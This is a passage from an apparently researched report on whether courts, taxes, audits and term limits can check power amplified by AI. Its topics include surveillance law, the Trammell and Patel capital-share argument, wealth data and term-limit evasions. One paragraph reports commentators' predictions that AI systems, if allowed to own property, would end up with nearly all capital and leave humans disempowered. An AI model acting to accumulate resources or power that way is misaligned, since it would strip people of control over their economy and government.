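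ABC News reported that the California ruling was still in effect at the time of the September decision. The Pentagon's own exclusion therefore remained in force, but the broader punishment did not. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the appeal as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

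The courts were deciding what the government may do to a company that declines to help it monitor Americans in bulk with AI, not whether the monitoring itself is allowed. Their answer still affects surveillance, because refusal only works as a check if companies can withstand the consequences. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that the September decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic was large enough to fight two lawsuits at once, but a start-up with one government customer would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

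### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union put some limits on surveillance into law before most police forces adopted the technology. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in most cases in public places. Police may still use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

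A country must first pass its own law to permit these uses. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The Act also bans companies and governments from building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This ban makes it harder to build a system that can recognise almost anyone.

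The exceptions still allow considerable surveillance. A terrorist threat can last for years, and a camera looking for one suspect has to scan everybody who walks past. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, where secrecy is greatest. It also treats identification after the event more leniently than live identification. The police can record a demonstration and search the footage later, under rules for high-risk AI that the EU has postponed. The prospect of being identified days later may deter people from attending about as much as the prospect of being identified on the spot.

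In Britain, which is outside the EU, police use facial-recognition vans that compare passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to send the vans. The judgment did not ban the technology, and police forces wrote more detailed policies and kept using it. In 2025 the government announced ten more vans.

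Hungary has come closest to openly using facial recognition against a political gathering inside the EU. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Civil rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act because attending a march is not comparable to the serious crimes the Act lists. But its legality depended partly on whether the police would identify people live or from photographs afterwards.

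The police banned the Budapest march planned for that June, and the city's mayor declared it a municipal event. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people came, making it the largest Pride march in the country's history. Many went because of the ban. The turnout does not show how many others stayed home for fear of the cameras, and a €500 fine is a much smaller threat than prison in China. In July the police announced that they would not take action against those who attended.

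## Whether AI concentrates wealth, and whether that wealth escapes political control

Courts and auditors can do little about a fortune made and held legally, so the main way to check wealth from AI is for voters or legislators to tax it. Whether they can still do so depends on how much wealth AI concentrates and whether the wealthy can block the tax or move their money out of reach.

### Why accumulation has corrected itself

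In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists thought he was wrong. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel agreed that he was wrong about the past but argued that AI would probably make him right about the future.

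Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as tools, factories and software. Until now it has needed workers, so when the rich accumulate more capital, each unit has fewer workers to use it and earns less. Workers have more equipment and earn more. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well makes money, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before.

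Trammell and Patel define full automation as a world in which machines could supply every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. Because robots in that world would not need human workers, they would stay useful as their numbers grew, and the share of income going to their owners would keep rising.

Economists describe how easily capital can replace labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is the same at every level of capital, the capital share, which is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, is:

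capital share = *aK*ᵉ ÷ (*aK*ᵉ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵉ), where *e* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, both set to 1 at the start, and *a* is capital's initial share of income. Suppose that share is one third, so owners receive $1 for every $2 workers receive. Capital then grows tenfold while labour and technology stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, *e* is −1 and the ratio of owners' income to workers' falls to a tenth, or $1 for every $20, which leaves capital's share at about 5 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, *e* is ½ and the ratio is multiplied by the square root of 10, which raises capital's share to about 61 per cent.

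| Elasticity | Capital share after tenfold growth | Owners' total income | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.2 times the old level | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 61% | 5.4 times | 1.7 times |

Workers gain in all three cases, so a rising capital share doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. But capital owners gain far more when the elasticity is 2. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, adding machines would not raise wages at all.

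Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland estimated an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment. That suggests AI has so far made skilled work more valuable. But their data on AI capital end in 2024, and AI systems have since become much better at working alone. Estimates based on past machines can't settle what full automation would do.

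### Who would own the machines

A rising capital share would matter less if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

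| Households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned listed shares, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. An ordinary house in Kansas City isn't used to build robots or run data centres, so its owner would gain little from automation. The companies that gain most may also be closed to small investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, and a very rich investor such as the sultan of Oman can buy a stake in a private AI company more easily than a nurse with a pension account can.

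Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at a level such as 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep growing, though, because the rich would probably still save more and have access to better investments. Founders of new companies now displace some old fortunes, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that rich families owned and passed on.

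Poor countries would fall behind too. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, partly because imported machinery made their cheap labour more productive. They would lose that advantage once labour is no longer scarce.

### Objections to the argument

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that this inequality would be a problem. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if machines can do every job, everyone can have every good and service, so it may not matter who owns the machines. He also expects people to keep finding work, as they did when agriculture's share of American workers fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent 200 years later and people moved into jobs that nobody could have imagined. He thinks some work will keep its value because a human does it.

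Trammell and Patel say in a note to their essay that full automation, as they define it, is compatible with human artists and athletes. It requires only that machine-made alternatives be good enough that people don't rapidly shift their spending to the human versions. A few beloved podcasters would not keep up labour's share of income. That share could hold if people spent an ever larger part of their income on other people's work, but nobody knows what people will want to buy in such an economy.

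Thompson thinks envy is what worries Trammell and Patel, and his point about abundance is a good answer to it. It is a weaker answer to concentrated power, because people with every material comfort may still have no say in how their country is run.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share but sees little reason to expect it to reach 100 per cent. It would do so if machines replaced people perfectly in every task. Otherwise capital would have to grow without end, and people would keep investing only if each new machine earned enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing workers but also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, each new machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year,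 however many already exist. Once returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

The formula supports his distinction between a rising share and a complete one. At an elasticity of 2 and starting from one third, capital would have to grow 324-fold to receive 90 per cent of income. But the rise could still be a political problem even if capital's share never reached 100 per cent. If capital received 70 per cent of national income and the richest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent of capital, as they do of listed shares, they would collect about 38 per cent of national income from capital alone. At a capital share of one third, the figure would be 18 per cent.

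The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds several of them absurd: that people will go on owning the capital, that they will make sensible decisions in a world of far more capable minds, and that governments will respect property rights forever. If the law lets AI systems own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. If the law forbids it, he expects them to find it hard to do business. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected similarly in a comment on the essay, predicting that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero.

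Mowshowitz and Kulveit expect ordinary people to lose their influence and the rich to lose control as well. Their objection means the argument makes most sense for a period in which AI has replaced much human labour but people still own the companies and run the governments.

### American fortunes since 2019

The richest Americans have grown much richer while investors have been betting on AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, analyzed Federal Reserve data on household wealth. The wealth of the top 0.1 per cent grew from $13.4 trillion at the end of 2019 to nearly $28 trillion in mid-2026, about 15 per cent of the national total, while that of the rest of the top 1 per cent grew 68 per cent. The Fed counts 136,779 households in the top 0.1 per cent, worth $204 million each on average. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

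More than half of the top group's assets are shares and mutual funds, and AI and technology companies drove much of the stock market's rise. The top 0.1 per cent own $16.2 trillion of these investments. The rest of the top 1 per cent own slightly more, but they have nine times as many households and keep more of their money in property and pension accounts.

Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave Osmonbekov several reasons for caution. The Fed assumes that every wealth group owns the same mix of shares, so its data can't show whether the very richest own more AI stock than other rich people. The data also cover whoever is in the top 0.1 per cent in a given quarter. If the founder of a young company replaces an heir whose business has shrunk, the group grows richer even though no family has stayed on top. Zwick suspects that the widening gap reflects unusual economic shocks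 rather than a deep change in the economy.

His caution has some historical support. The average household in the top 0.1 per cent is now 7.7 times as rich as one in the rest of the top 1 per cent, a record. The ratio reached 6.5 in early 1998, during the technology boom, then fell to about 5 by early 2003 and rose again to 6.3 in late 2007, before the financial crisis. A collapse in AI shares could shrink the new fortunes too.

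The AI boom also cannot account for the whole increase, because it followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years into the period. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, made a shorter comparison in a speech at Yale on November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), he said that the 400 richest Americans held about 3 per cent of national wealth in 2022 and roughly 4 per cent now. This increase fits the timing of the AI boom better, but Barr called the estimate rough because it combines a magazine's list of rich people with a Fed survey.

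The same survey found that the top tenth of households held nearly three quarters of American wealth in 2025 and the bottom half about 2 per cent. Business ownership explains much of the long-run gap, because middle-class households mostly own homes, which have gained value more slowly than businesses. Fortune reported that Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said at Davos in 2026 that the owners of the models, data and infrastructure were the first to profit from AI. AI has very probably added to the largest fortunes, but no available figure shows how much.

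### Workers' falling share of income

Barr also said labour's share of American income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives official figures of 63.9 per cent for early 2000 and 53.7 per cent for early 2026. In this series, labour's share is no longer at the steady 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues described.

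AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in labour's share, because the decline began more than 20 years before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind it mostly predate the AI boom (Roytburg 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). Companies had automated in older ways, invested in equipment and cut back on hiring after the pandemic. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew 1.7 per cent while hours worked rose only 0.3 per cent. Pay after inflation was flat or slightly down, while profit margins reached a record. Daco doubts that labour's share will necessarily stop falling at 50 per cent.

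*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found that the fall in labour's share of income since the pandemic followed the usual pattern, in which the share jumps in a recession and then declines during the recovery. Workers were receiving less of the income within each industry, as in the two previous recessions, and the economy had not shifted towards industries that employ few people. That leaves little of the decline to attribute to AI, although the analysis appeared in June and did not cover the latest drop.

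Some of the recent fall in labour's share may come from how statisticians measure it. Suppose a business has $100 to divide and pays $60 in wages, so labour's share is 60 per cent. If the official measure of output also includes $3 in customs duties, the share becomes 60 out of 103, or about 58 per cent, though no money has passed from workers to owners. The United States has recently collected far more in customs duties. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, leaves such taxes out and finds that labour's share fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Prakken's data stop at the first quarter of 2026, so they cannot show whether the record low in the next quarter was real.

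AI may still be too small a part of the economy to have much effect. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that quality-adjusted AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, which was still less than 5 per cent of the value of buildings and other structures. IANS's *US* (2026) quotes Barr as saying there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far, and that there was some evidence it was making workers more productive and creating new occupations.

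Whether AI concentrates wealth may depend on competition. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr described one future in which AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, and another in which a handful of companies keep most of the gains. The history of railways is mildly encouraging, since Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from them went to people who shipped goods, and little to the engineers or owners. Barr's earlier speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit most.

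So far, AI has raised share prices more than it has changed wages, and the profits investors expect may never arrive.

### From wealth to political power

Mowshowitz would happily let someone else own a galaxy if he could live comfortably and in peace, but he accepts that great wealth becomes dangerous when it turns into power. He quotes the technology investor Paul Graham, who says the rich can do this by tilting elections, bribing officials for pardons or buying up news media. Graham used to say that technology billionaires didn't do these things, but now says only that most of them don't.

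AI investors and executives are already spending heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) that opposes strict AI regulation. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

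These sums are large in politics but tiny for the people who could provide them. The $125 million is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of what the top 0.1 per cent of households have gained since 2019. If higher spending reliably produced the laws donors wanted, they could afford to spend far more.

The money didn't make AI popular, and Reuters reports that the November 2026 midterms swung partly on a backlash against AI's rapid expansion. But a super PAC can succeed without winning over the public if legislators fear becoming its next target. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the banking committee. Brown lost, and the next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry had wanted. Brown might well have lost anyway, since Ohio voted for Donald Trump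 by 11 points.

To measure the influence of money more systematically, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with what people of different incomes wanted. Once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, those of average citizens had almost no effect. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals, and that the rich got their way in only 53 per cent of the rest.

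We can't infer much about AI billionaires from either result, because "affluent" in this research meant richer than about 90 per cent of the population. A surgeon may want quite different laws from the founder of an AI company, and doesn't have the founder's means to fund a super PAC.

The evidence that money buys access is better. Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet them. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. Kang (2016) found that lobbying over energy laws changed a bill's chance of passing only slightly, but that the average return on the money was still above 130 per cent. The return can be this high because a single law may be worth billions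 to a company.

A fight over state AI laws shows both the strength and the limits of the industry's influence. In 2025 several large technology companies supported a plan to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state's law by itself.

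### Votes on taxing the rich

Trammell and Patel think that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme under full automation. As long as democracy lasts, they expect this tax to be easier to justify than today's income taxes, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Events in 2025 suggest that it would still be hard to win support for the tax.

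| Place | Proposal | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France | A minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes above €100 million | The National Assembly approved it in February, the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down in October |
| Switzerland | A 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs | 78% of voters rejected it |
| Britain | A general wealth tax | The government refused, but raised most tax rates on dividends, savings and rent by two percentage points |
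| Washington State | A higher tax on large capital gains | The state raised the rate to 9.9% on gains above $1 million |
| United States | An increase in the amount exempt from estate tax | Congress raised it to $15 million per person from 2026 |

These votes had little to do with AI, but they suggest that wealth has not formally escaped political control. Governments still had the power to tax it and used it cautiously. Lobbying may explain some of their caution, but it is a poor explanation for Switzerland, where most of the people who voted against the tax would never have had to pay it. Opponents there had warned that rich people would leave and the country would lose their taxes.

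The same fear shaped the argument in California, where campaigners proposed a one-off tax of 5 per cent on residents worth more than $1 billion, including on stakes in start-ups that they could not easily sell. Mowshowitz predicted in January 2026 that the tax would destroy San Francisco as a centre of technology, and noted that Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave the tax a 19 per cent chance of raising more than $1 billion. Mowshowitz admits that the industry has made such threats before without meaning them, such as when it claimed that an earlier AI safety bill would destroy California's AI industry. He thinks that bill would have had no practical effect.

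Research from Scandinavia suggests that some rich people leave when wealth taxes rise, but not many. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2024) found that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. Moving from California to Texas is much easier than leaving Sweden, so an American state might lose more.

### Capital that can move or disappear

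Automation would make capital more mobile. A company that builds a factory today needs skilled workers nearby, but a fully automated factory could be built almost anywhere. Owners could also shift capital between countries without shipping their machines. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the other. If it earns 100 per cent, as it might in an economy of self-replicating robots, that takes no more than a year.

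Governments can respond by acting together. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and even Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked partly because tax havens have small economies. If capital alone could produce growth, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

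Owners could not avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but Albrecht points out that they could still spend their money instead of investing it. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, and capital income is taxed at 50 per cent, a machine has to earn 8 per cent before tax or nobody will pay for it. Companies then buy fewer machines, each worker has less to work with, and wages fall. Albrecht concludes that workers would bear the tax, and that the damage would be worse if machines and people were easier to substitute for each other.

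This objection is serious while most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages become a smaller part of income, and a government could also pay the revenue back to workers. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, perhaps by a lot, but they still want it because they care about who owns the capital, whereas Albrecht's calculation is mainly about what workers earn.

Other taxes do less economic harm but also do less to limit concentrated power. A flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving, but it would let a few people go on accumulating companies as long as they lived modestly. Owners can't move land abroad, so a land tax is hard to avoid, but all natural resources together earn only about 5 per cent of national income. Taxing large inheritances looks more promising. About half of inherited wealth is money that people had meant to spend before they died, so an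 inheritance tax would probably discourage saving less.

A government could also tax AI itself. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, a separate tax on income from AI capital raises little today because there is so little AI capital. If the price of AI halved and companies bought much more of it, the tax could fund transfers that made low-skilled workers better off and left skilled workers and business owners slightly worse off. But it could not fund a basic income of about $12,000 a year without a broad tax on consumption, and together the two taxes would cancel the growth in AI investment that the lower price would otherwise bring. A legislature that passed the AI tax now, while there is little AI capital, would face fewer owners with a fortune to lose.

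## How well audits, term limits and citizens' assemblies restrain those in power

A legislature that taxes a fortune or bans a surveillance system still relies on ministers and officials to carry out its decision. Democracies use audits to keep them honest and term limits to restrict how long they hold office, and some now ask citizens' assemblies to settle questions that politicians would rather avoid. All three were in use long before AI mattered to politics. The evidence on audits is the best, because two governments assigned them at random.

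### Indonesian village roads

In 2003 the economist Benjamin Olken began an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than its usual annual budget. The national audit agency normally examined about 4 per cent of such projects. Before work began, Olken told some villages, chosen at random, that auditors would definitely come.

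The villages had to account for all the money, so any theft would show up as a gap between what officials reported spending and what the road really cost. To estimate the real cost, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about their wages. They also built test roads to measure how much material disappears when nobody steals. Olken (2007) reports in *Monitoring Corruption* that the certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, to just under 20 per cent.

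It may seem odd that so much money still went missing. But an audit deters theft only if a chain of further events is likely:

expected penalty = chance of an audit × chance that it finds proof × chance that someone acts on the proof × size of the penalty

Olken's experiment made audits about 25 times more likely, yet missing spending fell by less than a third. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which were not enough to prove a crime, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Some officials may also have profited in another way, since audited projects gave more jobs to their relatives.

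Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Sending out hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials explained their spending, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure noticeably reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers had a personal reason to check their pay, but they had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise steer them to their own supporters.

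### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place. The government published a summary online and sent the full report to prosecutors and the local legislature. In São Francisco do Conde, a town in Bahia, auditors found that the municipality had paid a firm with no construction experience R$5 million for nine kilometres of road. The firm had paid another company R$1.8 million to do the work and, it later emerged, had given the mayor's family an apartment.

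The lottery selected some municipalities for audit before the local elections of October 2004 and others afterwards. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used this random difference in timing to study 373 mayors who were eligible for another term. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chances of re-election. But when Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose reports listed the same number of corrupt practices, they found large effects in both directions.

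| What the auditors found | Effect of an audit before the election on the mayor's chance of re-election |
|---|---|
| Two violations | 7 points lower |
| Three violations | Almost 14 points lower |
| Two violations, in a place with one local radio station | 11 points lower |
| No violations, in a place with local radio | 17 points higher |

Voters apparently assumed some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than they had expected. Radio mattered because few Brazilians read newspapers and local stations carried most of the news about town politics. The lottery did not decide which towns had a radio station, so the radio results are a little less secure than the others. They still held up when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, population and political competition.

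Voters who remove a corrupt mayor may elect another, so it matters whether audits also reduce later corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) examined this using Brazil's audit programme, which had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015, with many municipalities audited more than once. The paper compared municipalities facing their first audit with others in the same rounds that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in those with an earlier audit. It was also 7.5 per cent lower for each additional neighbouring municipality audited, provided local media were present to report the findings.

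Fear of the law seems to explain most of this. An audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20 per cent. Avis and his co-authors used a model of how mayors weigh the risks of stealing to attribute 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to legal consequences. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8 per cent figure, which the lottery supports directly. Diaz (2023), in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash*, gives voters a larger role, arguing that Brazilian mayors act in advance to avoid punishment at the polls. If they do so by spending less, residents may get less corruption but also fewer public services, such as clinics.

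Publicity and the threat of prosecution probably affect different officials. When radio stations report an audit's findings before an election, voters can remove the mayor it names. The threat of prosecution can restrain later mayors, including those who cannot run again. In Indonesia, where prosecutions were rare and officials were neighbours of the people they had cheated, reading the findings in public had some effect without an election or prosecution.

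In both countries, though, the national government audited local officials who could not easily turn the auditors away. These studies are good evidence that audits restrain minor officials who answer to someone more powerful, but they don't test whether audits restrain the people at the top.

### What term limits do to behaviour

Mayors who cannot run again have less to fear from voters. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan used the Brazilian audit reports to compare first-term mayors with second-term mayors, whom term limits barred from the next election. First-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent less, a difference of about $55,000 in a municipality that received the average $2 million of federal money.

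Second-term mayors might steal more because they are more experienced at it, or because they are more skilful politicians who would have stolen more anyway. To address the second possibility, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and found similar results. They could not completely rule out experience, but the difference in stealing persisted among mayors with the same amount of political experience.

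The gap almost disappeared where a town had local media or a public prosecutor. Other checks can therefore make up for the lost incentive of re-election. This also means term limits harm leaders' behaviour most where the press and courts are weak, which is also where a way to stop a leader from staying forever is most needed.

Avis and colleagues cite a study of American governors that weighed both effects and concluded that term limits left voters 6 per cent worse off. But governors work under federal courts and a national constitution, and very few could have made themselves dictators. The figure is therefore weak evidence about term limits in countries where a president might never leave office.

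### How presidents stay on

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's permitted time in office ran out between 2000 and August 2018. It identifies 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of which succeeded. Most of the 60 attempts were by leaders who had first taken office through democratic elections.

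| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because anyone can count the years and see that a term limit has been violated. China's government routinely breaks the constitution's promise of free speech without changing the text, but it amended the constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay on as president.

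Courts have rarely stopped leaders from evading term limits. The Constitutional Court of Colombia stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that had stopped such an attempt. Courts played some part in 30 per cent of the successful evasions. Most failed attempts were defeated by popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso and Paraguay, where protesters set fire to the parliament building. A constitutional amendment takes time and happens in public, so opponents have something definite to organise against.

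Surveillance could affect term limits most by discouraging the protests that have enforced them in practice. If facial recognition discourages protest in other countries even half as well as it seems to have done in China, it would weaken that enforcement even if constitutions stayed the same.

### Evasions up to 2026

*Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a report for the democracy organisation Freedom House, describes a growing number of leaders who have prolonged their rule by removing limits on their time in office. One is Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who blamed Africa's problems on leaders who wanted to overstay in power when he became president in 1986. He is still president at 81.

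A popular recent way to weaken term limits is to lengthen each term, which lets the president say that the two-term limit still stands. Benin went from five years to seven in November 2025, as West Africa Weekly reports, and Ugandan lawmakers have been considering the same change. The Central African Republic went further in 2023, lengthening terms and abolishing the two-term limit, and El Salvador's legislature allowed unlimited re-election in July 2025. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the ruling party announced in 2026 that it wanted to change the constitution to allow President Félix Tshisekedi a third term, according to The African Mirror.

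Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution limits presidents to two terms and bars an incumbent from benefiting from a change to the limit. But on July 7, 2026, President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed an amendment that extends terms from five to seven years, moves the 2028 election to 2030 and lets parliament choose the president instead of voters. His supporters point out that he will still serve only two terms. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, calls this "a semantic sleight of hand".

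The Constitutional Court had rejected a challenge in June. *Rewriting Presidential Tenure* (Jain, 2026) explains that the challengers objected to Mnangagwa taking part in cabinet discussions about extending his own time in office, but the judges found that he had no enforceable duty to stay out of them. An opposition party then challenged the finished law, and that case was still pending in August. Protest was difficult too, because of repression that did not require AI. Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026) reports that critics were arrested and that police and unidentified armed men threatened and beat opponents, including at public hearings on the amendment.

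Limits on power have also held in some cases. Jain notes that Kenyans rejected a proposal for longer terms. In Senegal, President Macky Sall postponed the February 2024 election, but the Constitutional Council ruled the delay unlawful, and the country voted in March and elected an opposition candidate. Judges did better there than the earlier record suggested they would, though there were also large protests. In the United States, Donald Trump said before the November 2026 midterms that he would like to run again but acknowledged that the constitution prevents it, according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*.

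The design of a term limit may affect whether leaders obey it. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to leave if they are allowed to return after a term out of office. Rivals can use that time to build their strength, but a president who expects to return has reason to keep allies in the security services.

### What the successor inherits

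A president who leaves because of a term limit passes the surveillance system to a successor, usually with more data in it than before, so term limits don't fix any problem with the system itself.

Term limits may still do some good. A president who expects a rival to take over in a few years has a selfish reason to keep surveillance powers modest, because the rival could use them against the president's own party. This reason disappears if the president can pick a successor, so it applies only where the opposition has a real chance of winning.

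Even then, picking a successor has been a risky way to keep power. Versteeg and colleagues counted six attempts, of which four failed. Successors tend to realize that their patron no longer holds the powers of the office. In Angola, José Eduardo dos Santos handed the presidency to João Lourenço in 2017, and within two months Lourenço had dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company. A former president who kept hidden access to the state's surveillance or AI systems could watch for disloyalty and might keep power for longer. That is speculation, but it is a good reason to check who has access to those systems when a president leaves.

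The people who run surveillance can also outlast their supervisors. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, under eight presidents, and collected damaging information on politicians. In 1976, four years after his death, Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. A similar limit on the heads of agencies that use AI surveillance would probably do more than a presidential term limit to stop one person from controlling the files.

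Legislatures can also put time limits on data and on surveillance powers. If travel records must be deleted after 30 days, a new president inherits a month of everyone's movements instead of a decade. Expiry dates for surveillance laws are weaker, because legislators can renew the laws. Congress gave an expiry date to Section 702, which allows American agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and inevitably sweeps in some Americans' messages. By 2024, Congress had renewed the law three times.

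### Assemblies in Ireland and France

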